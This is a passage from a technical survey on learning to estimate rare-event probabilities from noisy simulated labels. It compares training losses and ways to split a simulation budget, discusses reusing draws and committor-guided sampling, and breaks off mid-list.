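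Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, relies on the assumption that making an input more extreme never takes it out of the event. A simulation in which the event doesn't occur therefore also rules out every less extreme input. Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to describe a set that contains every input not ruled out. It then finds the most likely point in this set, excludes everything beyond a flat surface through that point, and repeats the search until nothing is left. The final proposal is a mixture whose components are centred on the points found. The resulting estimate is an upper bound on p, apart from sampling error.

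In the running example, simulations at 3.9 and −3.9 would be enough to narrow the possible event to |Z| > 3.9, giving a bound of 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.5 times p. With no simulations at negative inputs, the whole negative half-line would count as part of the event and the bound would exceed one half. An unexplored region therefore makes the label too high, often obviously, whereas in ordinary importance sampling it makes the label too low with no visible sign.

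The bounds are biased upwards, and the bias varies between instances because it depends on how closely the network's set fits the event. A learner trained on them will predict an upper bound on p, which may be acceptable for safety testing but not for comparing instances with similar probabilities. The assumption about shape also excludes many events, such as the two-disc event from the cross-entropy tests, where moving far enough outwards from a disc leaves the event.

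## How the training loss decides what is learned from noisy labels

A model that varies smoothly pools the labels of similar instances and predicts a value near their center. The training loss determines whether that value is the mean, the median or something else. The choice hardly matters if the labels scatter symmetrically. But labels for small probabilities are usually skewed, with many somewhat too low and a few far too high, so these values can differ by large factors.

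Let Y be an unbiased label for an instance with true probability p, and let q now stand for the learner's prediction instead of a proposal. With enough data and a flexible enough model, q approaches the value that minimises the loss averaged over Y.

### Four losses

The average of the squared error (q − Y)² is (q − p)² plus the variance of Y. The variance doesn't depend on q, so the minimum is at q = p however noisy the labels are. A loss is called mean-seeking if its expected value is smallest when the prediction equals the average label. *PTNO* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify training networks on very noisy simulations of light and neutrons.

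Squared error measures absolute differences. A prediction of 10⁻⁶ for an instance with p = 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times too high, yet it adds only 10⁻¹² to the loss, the same as a 0.1% error for an instance with p = 10⁻³. If the training set contains both instances, training will do very little to fit the smaller probability.

Squared error on logarithms, (log q − log Y)², gives equal weight to equal ratios. Its minimum is where log q equals the average of log Y, so the learner finds the geometric mean of the labels, which is below p. Mitchell and Rotskoff (2024), in *Committor guided estimates of molecular transition rates*, work out the gap by expanding the logarithm around p:

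log Y ≈ log p + (Y − p)/p − (Y − p)²/(2p²).

The middle term averages to zero, and the last term averages to half the relative variance. Predictions are therefore about 0.5% too low when the labels have a relative error of 10%, and about 12% too low when the relative error is 50%. The approximation becomes inaccurate for noisier labels.

Minimizing the average absolute error, |q − Y|, gives the median of the labels. Raising q slightly brings it closer to every label above it and further from every label below it, so the average loss stops falling when half the labels are on each side. *Parametrizing the Detector Response with Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper on particle detectors, derives the results for both squared and absolute error. Pigeon and colleagues mention the two losses as alternatives for fitting a committor to simulated probabilities, but they give different predictions when the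 labels are skewed. For example, if more than half the labels are zero, absolute error gives a prediction of zero.

The Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing, is Y/q + log q. Its average is p/q + log q, whose derivative is (q − p)/q², so the minimum is again at q = p. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the full version, Y/q − log(Y/q) − 1, to score estimates against nearly exact probabilities. The shorter version omits the terms that don't depend on q, −log Y and −1. Because −log Y is infinite when the label is zero, only the shorter version works with zero labels.

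The average Itakura–Saito loss exceeds its minimum by p/q − log(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of p to q. A prediction ten times too high adds 1.4 to the loss and one ten times too low adds 6.7, whether p is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹.

### The log-normal example

Suppose the labels have mean p and their logarithms are normally distributed with standard deviation 1.5, which is about as noisy as an ideal splitting run with ten samples at p = 10⁻⁹. The mean of a log-normal variable is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so the median label is e^(−1.125) times p, or 0.32p. The geometric mean is the same because the logarithms are distributed symmetrically.

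| Loss | What the learner finds | Log-normal example | Effect of zero labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (q − Y)² | mean | p | no difficulty |
| Squared error on logarithms, (log q − log Y)² | geometric mean | 0.32p | loss is infinite |
| Absolute error, \|q − Y\| | median | 0.32p | prediction is zero if most labels are |
| Itakura–Saito, Y/q + log q | mean | p | no difficulty if some labels are positive |

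About 77% of the labels are below p. The 1.1% that exceed 10p contribute 22% of the mean, and a learner that gives them less weight can't recover p, however many instances it trains on. The relative variance is 8.5, so the approximation above would give 0.014p for the log-squared loss. The exact shift for log-normal labels is half the variance of their logarithms.

A constant factor of 0.32 would not change the ranking of instances, but the factor usually varies with p because labels get noisier as events get rarer. With ten samples per splitting run, the log-squared loss gives 0.54p at p = 10⁻⁵ and 0.33p at p = 10⁻⁹, which exaggerates the ratio between the two probabilities.

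### The price of learning the mean

A model for small probabilities usually outputs log q, which keeps q positive. The gradient of the Itakura–Saito loss with respect to log q is 1 − Y/q. At q = p, this gradient has mean zero and its variance equals the relative variance of the labels. Labels with infinite variance therefore produce gradients with infinite variance.

In the log-normal example, one label in a thousand exceeds 33p. At q = p, such a label gives a gradient below −32, while no label can give one above 1. Half the log-squared loss has the gradient log q − log Y, which is only −4.6 for a label of 33p when q is at that loss's minimum. Estimating the mean to within 10% takes about 850 labels, compared with 225 for the geometric mean. The log-squared loss therefore needs only about a quarter as many labels, but it estimates 0.32p instead of p.

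Training also depends on the initial prediction q. The Itakura–Saito gradient is close to 1 when q starts a thousand times too high, so the prediction comes down steadily, but it averages −999 when q starts a thousand times too low, which can make training fail. It is safer to start with predictions that are too high and put a floor under the q in the denominator. A floor also helps where all the labels are zero, because the loss is then log q, which falls without limit as q shrinks.

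A mean-seeking loss is worth this trouble when much of the mean comes from rare, high labels. Labels from the cross-entropy proposal for Z > 4 have infinite variance, but most are close to p. The log-squared loss would give a value within a percent or two of p, while a few enormous outliers could badly distort the estimate from a mean-seeking loss. In the log-normal example, the high labels matter much more to the mean and are common enough to learn from. No loss can correct the error when a proposal misses a region so completely that no training label includes it.

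### Cross-entropy and labels above one

Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, is −Y log q − (1 − Y) log(1 − q), where Y is the label and q is the prediction. It is linear in Y, so its average depends on the labels only through their mean, and it is minimized when q equals that mean. It works with labels from naive sampling and splitting, which always lie between 0 and 1.

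Labels from ordinary importance sampling can exceed 1. For |Z| > 4, labels that include a draw from the neglected half are extremely rare, but they are at least 26 million. When Y is above 1, the factor 1 − Y is negative and the loss falls without limit as q approaches 1. The loss averaged over all possible labels still has its minimum at q = p, but a flexible network can keep lowering its training loss by moving its prediction for an instance with such a label closer to 1. Capping labels at 1 prevents this but lowers their mean.

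Cross-entropy also gives little weight to small probabilities, though it is less extreme than squared error. A prediction that is wrong by a factor of ten adds a millionth as much to the cross-entropy loss at p = 10⁻⁹ as at p = 10⁻³.

### Dividing by the right quantity

Another way to make errors relative is to divide q − Y by a quantity roughly the size of p before squaring. Since p is unknown, the divisor is either the label Y or the prediction q.

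Dividing the error by the label before squaring it gives the smallest labels the largest weights. Tinits and Mann (2025), in *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, show that the prediction that minimizes this loss is the average of 1/Y divided by the average of 1/Y². In the log-normal example, this prediction is 0.011p.

Dividing by the prediction q causes the opposite error, because raising q reduces the penalty for large labels. Tinits and Mann find that the loss is then minimized at q = p + Var(Y)/p, which is 9.5p in the log-normal example.

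The remedy is to divide the error by the prediction but treat the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient with respect to log q is then 2(1 − Y/q), twice that of the Itakura–Saito loss, so the learner converges to p. Cao and colleagues use this loss, which earlier work on image denoising introduced.

They tried all three denominators on simulated light in a box containing absorbing blocks, with one training run for each. When they divided by the label, the network was predicting zero everywhere after 5,000 of its 300,000 training scenes. With an unfrozen prediction in the denominator, the total light was about 15 times too high. Training was stable only when the prediction in the denominator was frozen.

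Weighting labels by their estimated precision can fail in the same way as dividing by the label, because a label that is too low by chance usually has a low estimated variance too. Under naive sampling the estimated variance is about Y/n, so dividing by it gives low labels more weight, and a label of zero gets infinite weight. For splitting, the standard formula gives a variance roughly proportional to Y², so the weights favour low labels even more strongly.

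A weight is safe if it does not depend on the label's own error. It can come from the number of draws or the current prediction. An independent pilot run also works in principle, but Cao and colleagues found it disappointing in practice. Estimating the weights from separate simulations and correcting them for bias reduced the relative error of the predictions from 100% to about 72%, compared with 13% with the frozen denominator. The estimated weights were still very unstable because some pixels were zero in every simulation used to estimate them.

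### Huber losses, clipping and dropped zeros

Several standard techniques limit the influence of outliers. A Huber loss is quadratic for residuals below a cutoff and linear above it, so the prediction that minimizes it lies between the mean and the median of the labels. Label clipping replaces any label above a cap with the cap. Many training programs also clip gradients.

The table shows what these do in the log-normal example, along with the two kinds of variance weighting.

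| Change to a mean-seeking loss | Learned value |
|---|---|
| Huber loss with cutoff p | 0.55p |
| Huber loss with cutoff 10p | 0.90p |
| Labels capped at 10p | 0.90p |
| Itakura–Saito gradient of each label limited to −9 | 0.88p |
| Squared error, weights proportional to 1/Y | 0.11p |
| Squared error, weights proportional to 1/Y² | 0.011p |

All of these predictions are too low. An unbiased label can never be more than p below the true value, but it can be many times p above it, so limiting large errors removes much more from the high side than from the low side. A cap at 10p lowers the prediction by 10%, which may be reasonable in exchange for smaller gradients, but the cap has to be set for each instance without knowing p. A single cutoff for the whole training set doesn't work either, because a Huber loss with a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ behaves like absolute error at p = 10⁻³ and like squared error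 at p = 10⁻⁹. Applying the Huber loss to logarithms avoids that problem, but in this example the prediction is again 0.32p.

Dropping zero labels makes predictions too high under a mean-seeking loss, because the mean of the remaining labels is p divided by the fraction of labels that are nonzero. With naive labels from 65,536 draws each, predictions are 14% too high at a = 4 and too high by a factor of about 15,000 at p = 10⁻⁹.

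People who use the log-squared loss often replace zeros with a small constant instead, which makes the learned value depend on the constant. Suppose 8% of labels are zero, as in one of the two-channel splitting tests, and the rest are close to 10⁻¹⁰. Replacing the zeros with 10⁻¹⁵ lowers the learned value by a factor of 2.5, and using 10⁻²⁰ lowers it by a factor of 6.3.

### Correcting the bias of logarithms

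The log-squared loss trains smoothly, which is a reason to keep it and correct its predictions. The simplest correction adds half the variance of the log labels to the predicted logarithm. This is exact for log-normal labels. For ideal splitting with ten samples at p = 10⁻⁹, the corrected prediction is only 4% too high.

For splitting, an even better label is −J/n, where J is the number of removals. In the ideal case, J follows a Poisson law with mean n|log p|, so −J/n is an unbiased estimate of log p. A learner trained on this label with squared error finds log p without any correction, but only if the random walks move the samples well enough for the Poisson law to hold.

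The correction fails when a few rare labels account for most of the mean. In a simplified version of the two-channel test, one label in 2,500 is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and all the others are 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The mean is 7.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but training with the log-squared loss gives a prediction of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. Because the log labels have a variance of only 0.03, the correction raises this prediction by less than 2%, although matching the mean would require raising it about fourfold.

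Cao and colleagues tested a similar correction, based on the relative variance of ten simulations of each scene. Training on the logarithms of single simulations gave an error of 56%. Averaging the ten simulations before taking the logarithm reduced it to 25%, and adding the correction reduced it to 23%. An early version of their frozen-denominator model reached 17%. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that most of the improvement came from averaging and little from the correction. When all ten simulations give zero, their measured variance is also zero, so the correction cannot help.

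Median-of-means is another compromise. It divides repeated labels for an instance into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The averages are still skewed, though less than single labels, so their median is too low. In the log-normal example, it is about 25% too low with groups of ten and about 5% too low with groups of a hundred. A small bias therefore requires many labels per instance, and with that many the ordinary mean is often good enough.

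The network can also model the noise by predicting both the centre and the spread of the log labels, from which the mean label can be calculated. This doesn't require repeated labels, but it relies on the same assumption about the shape of the label distribution as the simple correction, so it would fail on the two-channel example too. Modelling the simulation's raw output is better when its distribution is known, as it is for the number of hits in naive sampling or the number of removals in ideal splitting.

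The Itakura–Saito loss is the negative log-likelihood of an exponential distribution with mean q, so it can be read as a noise model. Its advantage is that the mean of the labels still minimizes it when the labels are far from exponentially distributed.

### Experiments on simulated labels

Experiments that compare these losses directly on simulated event probabilities seem to be rare. The closest evidence comes from related quantities.

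In their main comparison, Cao and colleagues predict the brightness of light leaving a cloudy ball in each direction. Their labels are unbiased simulations with four samples per pixel, so the statistical problem is the same, although brightness is not a probability. The table gives their results on 100 unseen scenes. The second column is a geometric average over pixels for models trained on a million scenes. The similarity score compares the logarithms of the predicted and true images and is 1 for a perfect match.

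| Loss | Prediction as a share of the truth | Similarity, 100,000 scenes | Similarity, 1 million scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 53% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 2.2% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Frozen denominator | 99.9% | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Predictions trained with the log-squared loss were about 46 times too low, and all five training runs made almost the same error. Training on ten times as many scenes barely helped. Much of the bias probably comes from zeros, which made up a third of the pixels in a label on average. If the true brightness is 0.1, replacing a third of the labels with 10⁻⁶ lowers the learned value about fortyfold. Less noisy labels reduced the problem, and with 128 samples per pixel the log-squared loss scored 0.85 and the frozen denominator 0.95.

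Squared error had a different problem, which was poor accuracy on dim scenes. Its relative error on the dimmest scenes was 64%, compared with 29% for the frozen denominator, although it was much more accurate on the brightest, with 5.6% compared with 14.4%. Even with nearly exact labels for 10,000 scenes, squared error scored 0.63 and the frozen denominator 0.89. Weighing errors by ratio therefore helps even when there is little label noise.

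Mitchell and Rotskoff's work is closer to estimating event probabilities, because they learn committors. They prefer the log-squared loss, and Pigeon and colleagues report that it gave better results than losses without a logarithm. This supports measuring errors as ratios, but it isn't evidence against the Itakura–Saito loss, which also measures them that way. Their training targets are also less noisy than most simulated labels, because each target averages the network's own predictions at the ends of several short trajectories.

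They estimate that the resulting bias is only a few percent, arguing in part that the relative standard deviation of an average of n non-negative values cannot exceed 1. That limit applies only to the spread measured within a sample, and the true spread can be much larger, as with naive sampling of rare events. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves that the log-squared loss has the correct minimum when the averages are exact, but notes that estimating an average at every starting state makes the loss hard to scale.

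The main evidence against mean-seeking losses comes from image denoising. Tinits and Mann trained a network to clean up rendered images, using about 284,000 pairs of noisy images with eight samples per pixel. They tried 22 combinations of loss and compression. Squared error and the frozen-denominator loss are both unbiased, but they performed poorly because a few extremely bright pixels dominated training. The best results came from compressing the labels and predictions before comparing them, which introduces some bias. *Noise2Noise* (2018) also found that outliers stopped squared error from converging, but it reported good results with a relative loss. Tinits and Mann attribute the difference to their more complex model and larger, more varied training set.

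Their result shows that a small bias can be better than an unstable gradient, but their compression would not work directly for rare events. One function that worked well, v/(1 + v), is almost equal to v when v is 10⁻⁹, so it would barely compress such labels. Rescaling it to v/(v + p) would compress them, but with squared error it would give about 0.45p in the log-normal example. A possible compromise is to begin training with the log-squared loss, whose gradients are mild, and then switch to the Itakura–Saito loss with large batches to remove the bias.

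## Dividing the simulation budget between more labels and better labels

Suppose the label maker can afford B simulator draws and divides them equally among N instances, with m draws each, so that B = Nm. More instances means noisier labels. The best division depends on which part of the learner's error is largest:

- Independent label noise averages out as the learner pools similar instances.
- A bias that the labels share, or that the training loss adds, stays the same however many instances there are.
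- With too few instances, the learner has to guess how p behaves between them, and perfect labels would not help.

### Ten draws or a thousand

Let v be the relative variance per draw, so a label from m draws has relative variance v/m. If the learner fits K coefficients by least squares, with errors measured relative to p, the average relative variance of its predictions at the N training instances is about Kv/(Nm). For a given K and v, this depends only on the total number of draws, Nm. A neural network has no exact K, but the same reasoning applies if its output varies smoothly between instances.

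In the running example, the proposal N(4, 1) gives v = 4.5 at a = 4. The table compares two ways of using 100,000 draws, assuming that v is the same for every instance and K = 10. The last row applies if five numbers describe each instance and the instances form a grid.

| | m = 10 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | 10,000 | 100 |
| Relative error of one label | 67% | 6.7% |
| Noise in predictions, mean-seeking loss | 2.1% | 2.1% |
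| Bias, squared error on logarithms | about 20% too low | 0.2% too low |
| Grid values for each of five inputs | 6.3 | 2.5 |

Under a mean-seeking loss the rough labels are better, because the noise is the same and the instances cover the inputs much more densely.

With squared error on logarithms, the number of draws per label, m, has to grow with the square root of the budget. This loss introduces a bias of about v/(2m) on the logarithmic scale, which adding labels doesn't reduce. The bias is as large as the noise when m = ½√(vB/K), which is about 106 draws for this budget and about 1,060 for a budget 100 times as large. With only ten draws per label, about one label in a thousand also has no hits, which makes the loss infinite.

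### The theory of nested simulation

Banks and insurers face a similar choice when they estimate the risk of a portfolio. They simulate many market states (outer scenarios) at a future date and run inner simulations in each one to estimate the portfolio's value. Each scenario corresponds to an instance and the average of its inner simulations to a label, although the final aim is usually one summary of all the values, such as the chance of a large loss.

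Belomestny, Häfner and Urusov (2016), in *Regression-based complexity reduction of the nested Monte Carlo methods*, study option pricing, which applies a maximum to the inner averages. They find that more outer scenarios reduce the variance of the estimate, but only more inner simulations reduce its bias. The logarithm in a log-squared loss causes the same kind of bias, because it is also a nonlinear function of a noisy average.

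*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how the best split of a simulation budget B depends on how smoothly the value changes between scenarios. If nothing is known about how it changes, the number of scenarios should grow as B^(2/3) and the inner draws per scenario as B^(1/3). The error then shrinks as B^(−1/3), so ten times the accuracy takes a thousand times the budget. If the value changes smoothly enough for a regression to pool the scenarios, the inner draws per scenario can stay constant and the error shrinks as B^(−1/2). The paper's own theorem covers general least-squares learners, including neural networks, and bounds the error by a noise term that depends on the number of scenarios times the inner draws per scenario, plus the error of the best function the learner could have chosen.

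The theorem assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Labels from N(a, 1) meet this condition because their weights are bounded, but labels from the cross-entropy proposal with infinite variance do not.

The extreme case is one draw per instance. Feng and Song (2020), in *Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method*, report a 2015 result by Broadie and colleagues that, when every scenario gets the same number of inner draws, using one per scenario minimises a regression's error. The advantage lasts until the error reaches a lower limit that depends on the functions in the regression.

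### Experiments with a fixed budget

*Noise2Noise* tests this trade-off directly with a budget of 2,000 noisy photographs. Taking 20 photographs of each of 100 scenes and averaging 19 of them into a clean target gave the worst denoiser. Using the same photographs as separate noisy targets improved the result by several tenths of a decibel, where each tenth is about 2% in mean squared error. Taking two photographs of each of 1,000 scenes improved it again by a similar amount. The second improvement is the relevant one here, because some of the first probably came from showing the network more noisy inputs, which doesn't apply when the input describes an instance exactly.

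Fernandez-Arjona (2019), in *A neural network model for solvency calculations in life insurance*, gives each method 10,000 simulations to estimate an insurance guarantee's extreme gains and losses, such as those in the worst 1% of outcomes. The benchmark used a billion simulations, with 10,000 inner simulations for each of 100,000 outer scenarios. Plain nested simulation did best when its budget was split into 100 outer scenarios with 100 inner simulations each. Over 100 repetitions, its average errors on four tail measures ranged from 8% to 19%. The errors were 2% to 7% for a neural network with economic variables as inputs and 4% to 15% for one with the underlying random numbers as inputs.

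This is weaker evidence for rough labels than it appears. The networks learned to predict cash flows from complete simulated paths, which largely determine them, so the labels had little noise. The value in a scenario was then calculated by averaging the fitted function, an approach practitioners call "regress-later". "Regress-now" fits noisy averages directly to scenarios, which is closer to training on rare-event labels. *A machine learning approach to portfolio pricing and risk management* (2020) compares the two for neural networks and finds regress-later better. Its regress-later network also beat every other method tested, except in risk calculations with only 1,000 samples. A 1% tail is also not very rare by the standards of the running example.

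Feng and Li's *Sample Recycling Method* (2021) includes an experiment in which the labels were precise but too few. They estimated the expected loss beyond the 99th percentile for a portfolio of options on five assets. They fitted a regression with 26 coefficients to 50 labels, each an average of 1,000 simulated paths. Its mean squared error was 5.3, compared with 0.006 for full nested simulation. Tripling the number of labels reduced the error to 0.038. Fifty random scenarios contain on average only 0.5 beyond the 99th percentile, so the regression was probably extrapolating into the tail.

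### Fixed costs and uneven noise

Ten draws per label makes sense only if starting a new instance takes little computation. Suppose fitting a proposal takes c = 5,000 draws, as in five cross-entropy rounds of 1,000. A budget of ten million draws covers 1,667 instances at m = 1,000 and 1,996 at m = 10. The smaller m yields 20% more instances, but the noise variance of the predictions is 84 times as large.

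Suppose the true probabilities scatter around the learner's best fit with relative standard deviation τ. Each instance takes c draws to set up the sampler and m draws to estimate the label, and a single draw has relative variance v. The instance then contributes variance τ² + v/m and uses c + m draws. The best m minimizes the product of these two quantities, which gives m = √(cv)/τ, or 500 draws for c = 5,000, v = 4.5 and τ = 0.3. If one proposal network serves all the instances, c is close to zero and the best m is very small.

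Splitting has a different minimum, because even a small group of samples has to pass through every level to reach the event. At p = 10⁻⁹, an ideal splitting run takes about 4,200 simulator runs with ten samples and ten times as many with 100. The relative variance is 6.9 with ten samples and 0.23 with 100, so averaging ten small runs on different instances leaves about three times as much variance as one large run. The product rule therefore fails for these labels. It holds again if the learner trains on −J/n, where J is the number of removals and n is the number of samples, because the variance of that label is |log p|/n.

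Training also adds a fixed amount of time. *Efficient Valuation of SCR via a Neural Network Approach* (2016), on insurers' capital requirements, reports that training a new network for each valuation took as long as a parallel run of plain simulation. Reusing the trained network and adjusting it slightly for each new scenario saved time. In Fernandez-Arjona's study, training on 10,000 samples took under seven minutes, while generating an insurer's inputs can take hours or days.

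The noise may also differ between instances. The total relative variance of a set of labels is smallest when the number of draws for each instance is proportional to the square root of v, so an instance with 100 times the relative variance per draw gets ten times the draws. For the proposals N(a, 1), v only rises from 3.4 at a = 3 to 6.9 at a = 6, so equal numbers of draws are nearly as good. If the learner pools instances, it may be better to give more draws to those with low v, because each draw there is more informative. But neglecting the noisy instances would force the learner to extrapolate to them.

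### Networks that memorise their labels

The noise averages out only if the learner smooths over its labels. A large network trained for many passes over a fixed set can fit each label individually, and its predictions near a training instance then reproduce that label's error. With m = 10, that error is 67%, compared with 2.1% when the noise averages out.

*Noise2Noise* illustrates the effect in a milder case. On 860 computer-generated images, a network trained on noisy targets was 0.5 decibels worse (about 12% higher mean squared error) than one trained on nearly exact targets. After twice as many passes, it reached the other network's earlier accuracy, but that network had also improved, so the gap hardly narrowed. The paper attributes this to the small number of different noise samples in the training set. The noisy targets took about 2,000 times less computation, so it would have been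 practical to make many more of them.

The usual ways to keep a network from fitting label noise are to make it smaller and to stop training early. A held-out set of noisy labels is good enough for deciding when to stop. Under squared error, independent label noise adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so it doesn't change which model is best on average. If simulation is fast, one can also generate new labels throughout training, so that the network never trains on the same error twice.

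Cleaning up the labels before training is less certain to help. In *Image Restoration Learning via Noisy Supervision in the Fourier Domain* (2025), training on noisy targets gave results more than one decibel better for sharpening blurred images than training on targets cleaned by a standard denoising program. This is probably because the program removes some real detail along with the noise and makes similar mistakes in every image. Smoothing or truncating importance weights can cause similar systematic errors in rare-event labels.

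### Reusing draws across instances

The same draws can label many instances if the label maker reweights them for each one. In *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) draw one set of inner samples from a common density and, for each portfolio scenario, multiply each outcome by the scenario's density divided by the common one. This is importance sampling, so each label is unbiased under the usual support condition. If the simulator's output for a given draw does not depend on the scenario, labeling n scenarios takes no more simulator runs than labeling one.

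Sharing simulations between starting states saves computation but correlates the label errors. In the version of the running example with starting states, one standard normal step from x must end above 6. We can draw 1,000 end points from N(6, 1) and reweight them for every start between x = 0 and x = 3, where p runs from 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.35 × 10⁻³. The labels have relative errors between 6% and 8%, the same as with separate draws for each start. But the errors have a correlation of 0.99 between x = 1 and x = 2, and 0.95 between x = 0 and x = 3, so if one label is 7% too high, nearly all of them are too high by a similar amount.

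If the label errors have the same variance and a correlation ρ with one another, the relative variance of their average is

(v/m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The second term vanishes as N grows, but the first does not. Ten thousand labels computed from the same 1,000 draws are therefore hardly more accurate together than a single label. The test set needs separate draws, because test labels computed from the same draws would share the error and fail to reveal it.

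Reuse can still be the best choice for a fixed budget. If all 100,000 draws from the earlier comparison go into one shared set, each label in this example has an error of about 0.7%, compared with 2.1% for the ten-coefficient fit to independent labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their risk estimates falls as 1/B, the same rate as ordinary simulation without nesting. Judging accuracy by the number of labels instead of the number of draws would be misleading.

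This works so well here because one proposal suits every start. If two instances differ by a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 normal inputs, the average squared weight for moving draws from one to the other is e⁹, or about 8,100. Feng and Li therefore divide their scenarios into blocks and reuse draws only within a block. They tested this on a portfolio of three options, with a threshold at the 95th percentile of losses:

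| Method | Mean squared error | Seconds for 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws for each scenario | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,837 |
| Reuse, 2 blocks | 86 × 10⁻⁵ | 74 |
| Reuse, 5 blocks | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79 |
| Reuse, 8 blocks | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 81 |

The estimates within a block are either all too high or all too low. A flexible learner could mistake the resulting jumps between blocks for real changes in p.

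Feng and Song choose the reference scenarios more systematically. Before running any simulations, they calculate how noisy the weights between each pair of scenarios would be, and exclude pairs whose weights would have infinite variance. A linear program then finds the smallest set of simulations that makes every estimate precise enough. This reduced simulation effort by orders of magnitude in their tests. However, they use self-normalised weights, so for rare events their method would need draws that cover the bulk of each distribution as well as the event.

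Labels can share an error even when their draws are independent, for example if every proposal misses the same half of the event |Z| > a.

### Reliability of a road network

Nabian and Meidani (2017) used very precise labels in *Deep Learning for Accelerated Reliability Analysis of Infrastructure Networks*. They trained a neural network to predict the probability that a road connection between San Jose and Mountain View in California survives an earthquake. They simulated 100,000 patterns of road damage for each of the 3,000 earthquake magnitudes in the training and evaluation set. For 10,000 new earthquakes, the trained network took 0.71 seconds and direct simulation took 7,858 seconds. Both gave an average survival probability of 0.9001.

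The probability of failure ranged from about 2% at magnitude 6.7 to 37% at magnitude 7.9, so failures were not rare. Even at the low end, a label from 100,000 draws has a relative error of only 2%. Only magnitude varied between training instances, so much rougher labels would probably have been enough.

Their labels also shared an error. To save time, they used a second neural network to judge whether each damaged road system was still connected, and it wrongly classed up to four in 10,000 surviving systems as failures. This is harmless when the failure probability is 2%, but at 10⁻⁵, false failures could outnumber real ones by about 40 to 1 in every label.

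### Which instances to label

Choosing instances at random from the population of interest can leave very few at the rare end. If the thresholds in a training set of 10,000 instances are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, only about 13 exceed 5.5, where p is below 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Spreading the instances evenly over log p is better for a learner that should be equally accurate at every scale. Nabian and Meidani similarly drew more strong earthquakes than weak ones for their connectivity classifier, because failure probabilities change faster with magnitude when the earthquake is strong.

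Since p is unknown in advance, spreading the instances evenly requires a rough first estimate of p for each one. An ideal splitting run with ten samples is typically within a factor of four or five at p = 10⁻⁹, which is accurate enough. The label should then come from new draws, because choosing instances by their final labels biases the training set. If all labels below a cutoff are discarded, an instance with a true probability near the cutoff stays in only when its label happens to be high. With the log-normal noise from the previous section, the remaining labels for an instance whose true probability equals the cutoff are on average 3.4 times too high.

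The more sharply log p curves, the closer together the instances need to be. In the running example, interpolating log p linearly between exact values at a = 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives predictions of p that are up to 11% too low. With a spacing of 0.5, the largest error is about 3%. That spacing takes seven instances for one input, but a grid with seven values for each of five inputs has 16,807. Instances at the ends of the range are especially valuable because the learner would otherwise have to extrapolate.

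If each label takes minutes or hours, a grid of that size would take too long to compute. For labels this slow and up to about 10 or 15 inputs, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends Gaussian processes, which interpolate smoothly and also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. It recommends neural networks when there are many more inputs and labels are quick to make.

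Even spacing wastes simulations if the only question is whether p exceeds a safety limit. Feng and Song describe a 2011 method by Broadie and colleagues for a similar question about portfolio losses. It repeatedly runs the next inner simulation on a scenario whose estimated value is close to the limit relative to the estimate's error. For rare-event labels, the method would use few draws on instances that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and the resulting model would be accurate mainly near the limit.

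## Using the learned estimator to improve its own labels

Training can start before all the labels are made. Even a rough estimator contains some information about where the event lies, which can help in choosing a better proposal or score function for the next batch of labels. This works especially well for random processes, because the function being learned is also the best guide for the sampling.

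### The committor as a guide

The committor χ(x), as defined earlier, is the probability that a process starting at x reaches the target set B before another set, A. It is 0 in A and 1 in B, and everywhere else it equals its own average one step later:

χ(x) = Σ k(x, y) χ(y),

where k(x, y) is the probability of a step from x to y and the sum runs over all y.

For example, suppose a walker on the whole numbers steps up with probability 0.2 and down with probability 0.8, and the event is that it reaches 15 before 0. The committor at position i is (4^i − 1)/(4^15 − 1), which is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ at i = 1, 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ at i = 8 and 0.25 at i = 14.

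Importance sampling gives an exact label if we draw each step from x to y with probability k(x, y)χ(y)/χ(x). These probabilities sum to one over y because of the averaging relation. Each step then has weight χ(x)/χ(y), and when we multiply the weights along a path, the intermediate values cancel, leaving χ(start)/χ(end). Every path ends in B, where χ is 1, so every path has weight χ(start), the probability we want. This is the zero-variance proposal again, built one step at a time, and it still requires knowing χ in advance.

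A rough guess of the committor can be nearly as good as the exact one. If the guess is 4^i/4^15 at position i, it is a third too high at position 1. The walker then steps up with probability 0.8, and three quarters of the paths reach 15, each with weight 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. A label with 10% error takes about 33 paths, compared with 3.6 × 10¹⁰ for naive sampling. The guess could also be a thousand times too high everywhere without affecting the labels, because the steps depend only on the ratios of its values.

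Splitting can work with an even rougher guess, because it uses the score function only to rank paths. Any score that puts states in the same order as the committor works equally well. If two states have the same committor, the algorithm can copy either one, since both are equally likely to lead to the event. Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021) note in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* that with the committor as the score, splitting with many paths reaches its ideal relative variance of |log p|/n. In the walker example, position already ranks the states correctly, so there is nothing to learn. Learning becomes useful when the state has many variables and nobody knows how to rank them.

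To guide sampling in this way, a model must take as input both the system and either the state of the simulation or its random inputs. A model that only maps systems to probabilities may predict that one shield design lets through more neutrons than another, but it can't predict which neutrons will get through.

### The loop

The label maker and the learner can take turns:

1. Train a rough estimator on whatever data are available.
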